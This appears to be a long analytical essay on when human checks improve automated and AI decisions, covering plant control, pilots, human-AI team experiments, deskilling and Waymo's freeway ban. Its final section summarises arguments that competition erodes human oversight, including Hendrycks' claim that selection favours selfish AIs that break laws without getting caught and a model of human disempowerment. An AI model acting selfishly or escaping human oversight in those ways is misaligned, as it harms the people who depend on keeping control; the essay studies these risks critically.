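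Operators who take over from automation need skills that fade without use and an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In an emergency they don't have that time. She also warned that later operators would lack the experience of the people the first automated plants relied on, who had learned to run them by hand. She saw a final irony in that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

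Bainbridge explained where the difficulties come from but did not measure them, and her argument doesn't imply that automation makes a plant more dangerous. Suppose operators who run a plant by hand face 100 disturbances a year and mishandle 2% of them, causing two accidents. After automation, only five disturbances a year reach the operators, but they are out of practice and mishandle 10%. The plant then has one accident every two years, a quarter of the earlier rate, even though the operators are five times as likely to mishandle each disturbance they face.

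### Software that replaced manual control

In early 2022 the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let AI run a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, for 35 days. Ordinary automatic controls had not worked on this column, so operators had adjusted its valves by hand around the clock. The AI used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. It trained on a simulator, and engineers checked it against past operating data before connecting it to the plant.

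The AI kept the product within specification and made good use of waste heat. The plant adopted it permanently in 2023, and the companies reported that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. They have an interest in promoting the technology, but a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller that spoiled its product. The AI controls only one part of the plant, inside a conventional control system that keeps its own safety functions, and operators still run the rest.

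Google made a similar change in cooling its data centres. In 2016 it reported that software from its AI laboratory DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The software only recommended settings at that stage, and operators found carrying them out took too much effort. In 2018 Google let the software control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks the best combination within the safety limits. Savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over its first months in control.

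Google's engineers gave up some savings by keeping the software within a narrow operating range. The software discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence, and a separate local system checks each instruction against limits that operators set. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and simpler automatic rules then take over. Savings may be smaller elsewhere. DeepMind and its partners saved about 9% and 13% in a later trial at two commercial facilities.

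In both cases, requiring a person to make or carry out each decision had become a waste of effort. The task suited software because sensors measured the result within minutes and a poor setting usually did little harm before someone could correct it. But the companies measured energy and product quality, not accidents, so we can't tell whether the plants also became safer.

### Running by hand after a cyberattack

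On 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and couldn't stop it. The hackers also wiped computers and disabled equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely.

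Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. Two months later, staff were still operating some breakers manually. Without manual switches, many customers would probably have had no power until engineers rebuilt the links.

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro lost much of its computer network on 19 March 2019 to ransomware, software that encrypts files until the victim pays. The company, which had 35,000 employees in 40 countries, refused to pay. Its smelters kept production close to normal with more manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts ran at about half capacity in the first days. Workers used paper copies of orders, and retired employees returned to some plants to help run them the old way.

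Norsk Hydro put the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550–650 million kroner (roughly $65–75 million), equal to only about a day and a half of its sales. A complete stop could easily have cost more, especially at the smelters, where metal solidifies and damages the equipment if production stops for several hours.

The retired workers' return fits Bainbridge's warning about relying on an earlier generation's skills, because those workers won't always be available. A company that wants this protection has to keep manual controls and paper records and pay for regular practice. Like insurance, this spending will appear to achieve nothing in most years. The protection doesn't require operators to approve the software's decisions on a normal day. People also helped cause the damage they later limited, since both attacks began when employees opened infected e-mail attachments.

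### Do pilots save 157,000 flights for each accident?

Two flights in 2009 offer opposing evidence on whether pilots make aircraft safer. In January, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet just after take-off from New York. Its pilots landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. In June, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted wrongly and stalled an aircraft they could still have flown, and all 228 people aboard died.

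Accident records make pilots look worse than they are, because investigators study the errors that lead to crashes while nobody records most of the problems pilots solve. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a mistake from the Second World War, when military planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that they should protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. In 2016 Uber, which was planning air taxis, argued that pilot error was a leading cause of fatal crashes and that full autonomy would therefore be safest. That doesn't follow unless we also know how many crashes pilots prevent.

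In *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, NASA researcher Barshi (2025) presents a calculation meant to fill the gap. Jets made 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, and human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents.

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots managed a malfunction, or human error contributed | 48.8 million | 310 |
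| Neither | 195.2 million | 78 |

Dividing the two numbers in the top row gives the claim that pilots save about 157,000 flights for each accident they help cause:

(244,000,000 × 20%) / (388 × 80%) ≈ 157,000

Barshi goes further and divides the number of flights without an accident by the number of accidents, which gives 628,865. Barshi reasons that pilots intervene in some way on every flight, but the ratio therefore also counts flights where nothing was wrong as accidents that pilots prevented.

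Even the lower figure assumes that every malfunction would have ended in an accident without the pilots. That would mean a fifth of all flights, or nearly 49 million in ten years, would have crashed. But a malfunction may be a failed pump with a working backup, and Holbrook and colleagues note that recovery is seamless in most cases.

A better estimate would multiply 157,000 by p, the share of these malfunctions that would have led to an accident if nobody had acted. If p is one in 1,000, pilots prevent 157 accidents for each one they help cause. If p is one in 10,000, they prevent about 16, and if it is one in a million, they help cause about six times as many as they prevent. Nobody knows p, and the other inputs matter much less. For example, replacing the 80% with 60% would only raise the ratio from 157,000 to about 210,000.

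Even if we knew p, we still wouldn't know how an aircraft designed to fly without pilots would perform. Engineers leave some malfunctions for pilots to handle because they know pilots will be there, but they could automate many of those responses. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out dangers that pilots avoid before anything breaks, such as flying into a storm. In data on more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, only 12.4% of flights fully kept to the published route and altitudes. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that some of the deviations were sensible adjustments, but the data don't show how many.

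### Two pilots, one resting, or one alone

The best evidence on what a pilot adds comes from experiments by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which tested how well fewer pilots could cope. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises the study. Eighteen two-pilot airline crews flew a realistic Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver towards Albuquerque and dealt with six kinds of failure. Some flew as a normal pair. Others flew as a reduced crew, with one pilot resting, unable to see or hear the cockpit, until the other called for help. In the third arrangement, one pilot flew alone.

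One failure was a hydraulic leak that disconnected the autopilot but left a second one available. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* that normal pairs began the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, while reduced crews and single pilots took about three times as long. For the reduced crews, the difference came mainly from a fixed two-minute wait before the resting pilot could return. The single pilots had to find the right page while flying the aircraft.

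Two pilots flying alone lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and descended almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. The other, busy with checklists, let the aircraft descend 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes without switching on the working autopilot. That descent was within the air traffic controller's clearance, but the pilot had not expected it. In one reduced crew, the returning captain wrongly assumed that the first officer had done the first part of the checklist, so the crew left pumps running that could have overheated. All 18 flights landed safely at Albuquerque.

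Losing both generators was much harder to handle. The failure disabled the autopilot and many instruments at night in bad weather, and battery power was guaranteed for only 30 minutes. Most crews returned to Denver, where the cloud was down to 500 feet. Grand Junction, a less obvious choice, had clear air below 10,000 feet. The results below, with six flights in each column, come from *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues.

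| | Two pilots | One resting at first | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted to Grand Junction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Landed hard enough to burst tyres | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Left the side of the runway | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pilots who flew alone all chose Denver almost at once, without asking about better weather nearby. One of them forgot to extend the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of about 140. According to the overall report, which Werfelman quotes, every crew completed a safe landing, although two aircraft left the runway.

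Six flights per group are too few to estimate how often such things would happen, and some of the differences could be due to chance. No crew, including the normal pairs, managed the cabin pressure properly, and every approach was unstable at some point below 1,000 feet. A recently hired first officer gave one of the best performances, and a captain with many flying hours gave the worst. Etherington and colleagues conclude that flying by hand takes recent practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

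Pilots also rated the safety of each flight and considered flying alone unacceptable even when nothing failed. Their experience is a reason to take these ratings seriously, but they have jobs to protect, so the recorded mistakes are stronger evidence.

The experiments compared two pilots with one, not pilots with full automation. They also used a cockpit with old technology. Etherington and colleagues think that the electronic checklists and better warning displays on newer aircraft would have made the generator failure much easier to handle. So the second pilot was partly making up for poor design, and better software might do that instead. A computer may also be able to replace a second pilot's knowledge that Grand Junction is worth asking about, since it could compare the weather at every airport within range.

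### Fewer pilots and the two-pilot rule

Using fewer pilots would save airlines money and help those that struggle to recruit. Since 1984, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has allowed lone pilots to fly some small Cessna business jets designed for two pilots. The FAA granted the first exemption partly to reduce operators' costs, and said that no data specifically showed a loss of safety.

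In September 2026 the FAA decided to end the training exemptions that let one pilot fly some jets designed for two. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that over 18 years, these jets had about twice the accident rate when flown by one pilot as similar jets approved for one. Both groups flew with a single pilot, so the figure doesn't show that a second pilot halves the risk. The FAA also counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown. Poor training could explain part of the difference, because the FAA found that many training providers had broken the conditions of their exemptions, in some cases with falsified records. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two business-jet groups have asked the FAA to publish its data.

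The push to change the rule for large passenger jets has gone furthest in Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can rest in turns. Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied for approval to let one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests, Travel Tomorrow reports. Airbus said this would let crews organise their time better. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) say more directly that the aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights.

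By a rough calculation, an airline could save money by flying with one fewer pilot, even if that doubled the accident rate and the airline paid the full cost of every accident. The jets in Barshi's figures had about 1.6 accidents per million departures, most of them not fatal. Suppose each accident costs $1 billion on average, and removing a pilot saves $3,000 per flight. Doubling the accident rate would then cost an extra $1,600 per flight, which is less than the saving. But EASA requires the new arrangement to be at least as safe as two pilots, however much money it saves.

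The study for EASA found several reasons to doubt that it would be. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone for 120–150 minutes at a time, whereas current rules limit a pilot's nap in the cockpit to 45 minutes. A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests of the idea in an Airbus A350 simulator, with failures and a medical emergency. The researchers told the returning pilot to take no part in decisions for the first 15 minutes. Most crews struggled to follow this rule, and several pilots considered it unrealistic.

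The pilot left alone might also fall ill. In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The autopilot kept it steady, but nobody could have responded to a failure or a radio call. A second person in the cockpit can also guard against a deliberate act. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard. EASA warns in a safety bulletin that leaving one pilot alone can lead to long periods of unmonitored flight and possible loss of control, even with modern equipment.

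In June 2025 EASA concluded that safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits (AIN, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, 2025). EASA lists illness, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and toilet breaks as the main concerns. This doesn't prove the proposal is unsafe, because the simulator study had too few crews for statistical analysis, and Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge the manufacturers' supporting systems without details the manufacturers had not supplied. But those who wanted to remove a pilot had to prove it was safe, so a lack of evidence was enough to keep the two-pilot rule.

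Commercial pressure for smaller crews persists. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030. EASA has since refocused its work on "smart cockpits", but *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), from ALPA, the main US pilots' union, warns that the push for smaller crews continues. In December 2026 the ITF, a federation of transport unions, joined the pilots' campaign and called the plans cost-cutting. Its statement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, says that some airlines support the manufacturers. The unions also want to protect jobs, though that doesn't make their safety concerns wrong.

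For now, before EASA considers smaller crews, it wants manufacturers to prove the new technology on normal flights with two pilots. Airlines would have to buy the equipment before they could save on wages, which weakens the commercial case. But the flights would show how often the equipment catches a pilot's mistake, and how often a second pilot catches something the equipment missed.

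## When does a person improve on the machine, and does that last as machines improve?

The cockpit experiments were too small to show how often a second pilot catches a mistake. Simpler tasks are much cheaper to study, and the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled show fairly clearly when a person helps. Chess is a better guide to how long the help lasts.

### When people helped in experiments

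The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 results. They measured different things, such as accuracy, error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

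| Person and machine together, compared with | Hedges' g | On that test |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 6.4 points higher |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | 2.3 points lower |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 4.6 points higher |
| The better of the two, where that was the machine | −0.54 | 5.4 points lower |

In more than 95% of the arrangements, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to follow its advice. If so, people are worse at supervising a machine when it outperforms them.

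The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the combination. If a person and a machine are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and the combination has to beat that higher score. But this bias would lower the figures in both of the last two rows, so it can't explain the large gap between them.

The kind of task mattered too. Combining people with AI hurt performance when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to help when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though the second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the machine's confidence made no difference on average, perhaps because that confidence is often a poor guide to whether the machine is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AI advisers, each right 66% of the time. Participants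 more often beat both their own unaided score and the AI's when the AI's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong.

Most of these experiments used tasks that researchers had set up for the study, and many participants were students or online workers with little at stake. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if we count only studies from 2022–23. So the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or bank.

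In October 2026, the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

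Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results included the AI's score on its own, which is needed to tell whether the person added anything. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the breast screening evidence, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments with divided work may also have differed in other ways.

### How often people follow wrong advice

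Automation bias is one reason combinations fall short. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. A hospital that judged its reviewers by their normal accuracy would therefore greatly overestimate how many of the AI's errors they would catch.

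Better machines can make this worse. In a 2022 experiment that the same paper cites, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Checking a reliable machine less is reasonable, but these recruiters evidently checked too little.

People also reject good advice, as participants did when Agarwal and colleagues showed them confident estimates from an AI. Telling reviewers to trust the machine less would reduce overreliance but lead them to reject more good advice.

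### Why better machines leave less for a reviewer to do

Emanuel's point about doctors who check a nearly perfect AI applies to any reviewer, even one whose skill and attention never change. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Share of overrides that are right | Break-even ratio |
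|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 61% | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 199 | 13% | 6.6 |
| 0.05% | 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 67 |

Even a free review is worth having only if the harm from a missed error, divided by the harm from a wrong override, exceeds the break-even ratio.

In general, let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer detects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of overrides that are right, which the override rule calls h, is then

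h = ed / [ed + (1 − e)f]

and the break-even ratio is

B / L = (1 − e)f / (ed)

When e is small, halving it roughly doubles the ratio.

If a missed error costs $9,000 and a wrong override costs $1,000, the review is worth $251 per case when the machine errs 5% of the time. At 0.5% it is worth $7.10, which would hardly pay for a minute of a specialist's time. At 0.05% the review loses about $17 per case. Even a perfect reviewer would then be worth only $4.50 per case, because so few errors remain.

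Automation bias speeds up the decline. If the person reviewing the machine with a 0.5% error rate relaxes and catches only 30% of its errors, 7% of the overrides are right, and the break-even ratio doubles to 13.

An organisation can slow the decline by sending the reviewer only doubtful cases. Suppose the machine errs in 50 of 10,000 cases and refers 500 to the reviewer, including 40 of those errors. The same reviewer, catching 60% of the errors referred, would correct 24 and spoil about nine right answers, so 72% of the overrides would be right. However, the reviewer would never see the other ten errors.

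It also helps if a disagreement leads to a second look instead of an immediate override, because a false alarm then wastes some time but doesn't make a correct answer wrong. And each missed error may do more harm as machines improve, because people trust reliable machines with more important work. A reviewer who isn't worth paying to check $100 refunds may be well worth paying to check $10 million transfers, even if the machine makes far fewer mistakes.

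### When the experts' answers were wrong

A recent test in theoretical physics shows how this can happen with experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone in a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each.

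The AI made only one real mistake, though the researchers at first thought it had made several more. When they went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the AI's answer was right in every one of these cases. If the specialists had overruled the AI whenever they disagreed with it, they would mostly have replaced right answers with wrong ones. Comparing the answers was still useful, because it led the specialists to find their own errors.

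The same experts would have been much more useful with a weaker AI. GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the problems, and Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. If we apply the 60% and 2% from the table above, about 98% of a reviewer's overrides of GLM 5.3 would be right, compared with 38% for GPT-6 Astra. So whether an expert check makes sense can depend on which model a physicist uses.

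These problems had definite answers that known methods could reach. Chandra and colleagues think people are still needed to choose worthwhile questions and to switch to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard. In their experience, AI agents tended to propose problems full of uninteresting detail, though they acknowledge that others may have had different experiences. If they are right, physicists now contribute most by choosing and simplifying problems, before there is any answer to check.

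### How long people improved on chess engines

In chess, we can track how much human help was worth for decades after machines overtook people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov played the first match in which both players could consult a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, in which engines could play alone or people could use them however they liked. Players called a team of people and engines a centaur.

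Centaurs did better than engines alone in a series of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008, according to *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). Amateurs who were good with chess software won the first one, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. So the people seem to have contributed skill at running the engines as much as skill at chess.

An analysis of the moves themselves is less favourable to the centaurs. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 engine to judge about 850 centaur performances and a similar number by engines alone from those years. The centaurs chose the 2013 engine's preferred move more often and produced 85 of the 100 best performances on that measure, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than those of the engines playing alone.

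By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. Nickel, who directed that year's tournament, reports that after 18 of 29 rounds they led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5. The centaurs had played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of those 96 games. If they had played White in half the games, with the same average result for each colour, they would have scored about 54% instead of 56%.

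Of the centaurs' 24 wins, 20 came with White. Nickel concludes that their advantage came mainly from the opening moves and almost vanished if they gained nothing there. People could also compare several engines and choose which lines to analyze further, but they lost time and sometimes made mistakes operating the software. One private engine on powerful hardware tied the centaurs, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

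Centaurs no longer led at a similar tournament in 2017. In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by Ozymandias and Steamhammer, a participant posted a table that shows two engines tied for first after 20 rounds with 11.5 points each, while the best centaurs had 11. Almost nine in ten games were draws, so a half-point gap means little, but nothing suggests that people were still helping.

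Centaurs, or humans playing with engines, therefore probably lost their advantage over engines alone between 2014 and 2017, about ten years after engines became too strong for any unaided person. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* dates that earlier change to around 2005. The exact year centaurs lost their advantage is uncertain because few tournaments let them play engines, and the entrants differed from year to year.

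In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, people now seem to add little to the engine's play. According to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the world championship that began in 2022 had 126 draws and no wins, and a 2024 qualifying event had 136 draws and one win, which came after the loser blundered with a move that wasn't among the engine's top five suggestions.

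These players all had engines, so the draws don't directly compare people with engines alone. Chess may also be a draw when both sides play well enough, which would leave no room for anyone to improve the result, a limit that doctors and lenders don't face.

Chess also differs from lending in that the player and the engine have the same information, the whole board, so people could help only by thinking better or by using the engines well. The Chinese loan officers had soft information, which a better model can't use until somebody records it. Their advantage could outlast many improvements in the model's reasoning, but it could disappear quickly if an AI system started interviewing the applicants.

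### Do people lose the skill they need to check the machine?

The calculation above held the reviewer's skill constant, but Bainbridge warned that unused skills fade. The best-known recent test of that warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 but did not use it for every patient. Their 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compares only colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

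Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. Patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and it isn't clear that those examined without AI in the second period were chosen at random. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that seasonal changes could explain the result, and found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

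A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
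|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group's performance had changed significantly by the end. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The studies also tested different situations, because the Polish doctors kept using AI on other days and may have grown used to waiting for its marks, while the Norwegian doctors knew they no longer had it. Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups of researchers.

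A third study, from Japan, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI kept improving. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without AI as with it. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the explanation is uncertain, but the difference is a reason to count dangerous growths separately from harmless ones.

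Even if the Polish result is right, using AI could still help patients overall. Zhou cites 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers it by six when AI is off, doctors find adenomas in more patients overall as long as AI is on for more than 43% of them. The loss of skill matters more if the hospital relies on the doctor to catch what the AI misses, because the doctor may be getting worse at this while the hospital's plans assume no change.

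New staff may never acquire the skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly at diagnosing errors, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. One short task can't show what happens over a career, but the article also describes accountants who had relied on automated software for more than ten years and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks without it.

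### Driverless cars and closed freeways

Waymo's driverless cars show that a machine can be much better than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A person who often took over in ordinary traffic would probably make the car less safe.

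But on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo says there were no collisions and nobody was hurt.

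Most drivers would understand that a police car weaving across the lanes means they should slow down, even if they had never seen one do it. Such situations are too rare to much affect an average over millions of miles, but a car that drives into a group of road workers could kill several people at once.

A safety driver in every car would be an expensive way to catch these errors and would have little to do for thousands of miles. Officials instead used their authority to stop the cars on a whole class of roads. That one decision covered every car in the state, and Waymo went further by pausing freeway driving nationwide, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. People can still check a machine this way when it is too good for them to improve on its individual decisions, because they are looking for a pattern across many cases.

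Stopping the cars could also cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. The 82% figure isn't enough to determine whether it would, because it is an average over all roads, and Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas. Officials would need Waymo's crash rate on freeways alone and an estimate of how often its cars would enter a work zone with people in it.

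## When does competition reward a human check, and when does it remove it?

Unlike the California officials who could order Waymo's cars off the freeways, a company deciding whether to keep its own human check always has to worry that a competitor will gain from its decision. Several writers on AI argue that this competitive pressure will remove people from most important decisions, even if everyone would be better off keeping them there.

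### Three arguments for erosion

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how safety can suffer in a race even when every competitor cares about it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

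A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By lowering its safety level by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

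e × safety / μ = 1/n, so safety = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of a disaster when μ is 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

Every team would do better if all were careful, but each gains by being slightly less careful than the others. Knowing more about rivals can make this worse. If two teams with an e of 1 know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader's safety level is then no higher than its lead over the other team. The risk falls when μ is larger, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

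*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a finish line. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies use different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that work. At first, people check an AI's work carefully. After months or years in which it needs no correction, companies remove the check to save money, and any that keep it lose to their competitors.

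The argument's other premise is that selection tends to favour selfishness, which Hendrycks defines as behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to make more money and gain more users. Hendrycks sees erosion in the history of AI. People could inspect the rules that Deep Blue used to play chess, but developers replaced such programs with systems that learn for themselves, which perform better and are much harder to understand.

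In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from individual firms to whole economies and governments. They argue that these systems have served people partly because they needed them. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend, while states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people, this need fades. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind and may be unable to compete at all. Other pressures add to the effect of competition. For example, companies use their profits from AI to influence politics, and they stop training people for work they expect to automate.

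This argument holds even if organisations remove only the checks that don't improve decisions. A reviewer who never makes the AI more accurate still earns a wage, and is one of many people whose cooperation an employer or a government needs. A software team may be no worse off for letting an AI agent proceed without permission prompts, but if every organisation did the equivalent, people could lose much of their influence without any single decision getting worse. The override rule doesn't account for that loss, because it counts only the errors that a reviewer corrects or introduces.

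### Replies to the arguments

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that is highly capable across a wide range of tasks) is in no one's interest, not even a powerful country's. They argue that racing greatly increases the danger, including that of nuclear instability, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, e is smaller than the racers think, and in the table, halving e eliminates the risk for two teams. But the racers act on their own beliefs about e, so a mistaken fear of losing is enough to start a race.

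Later models disagree about whether fear of a disaster restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit both rivals equally cancels out of their decisions. Suppose an AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it. A country that holds back while its rival goes ahead still faces the 10% risk and gives up the prize. By contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes the risk falls on the developer who cuts corners, which gives that developer a reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk and choose how fast to advance. They keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high.

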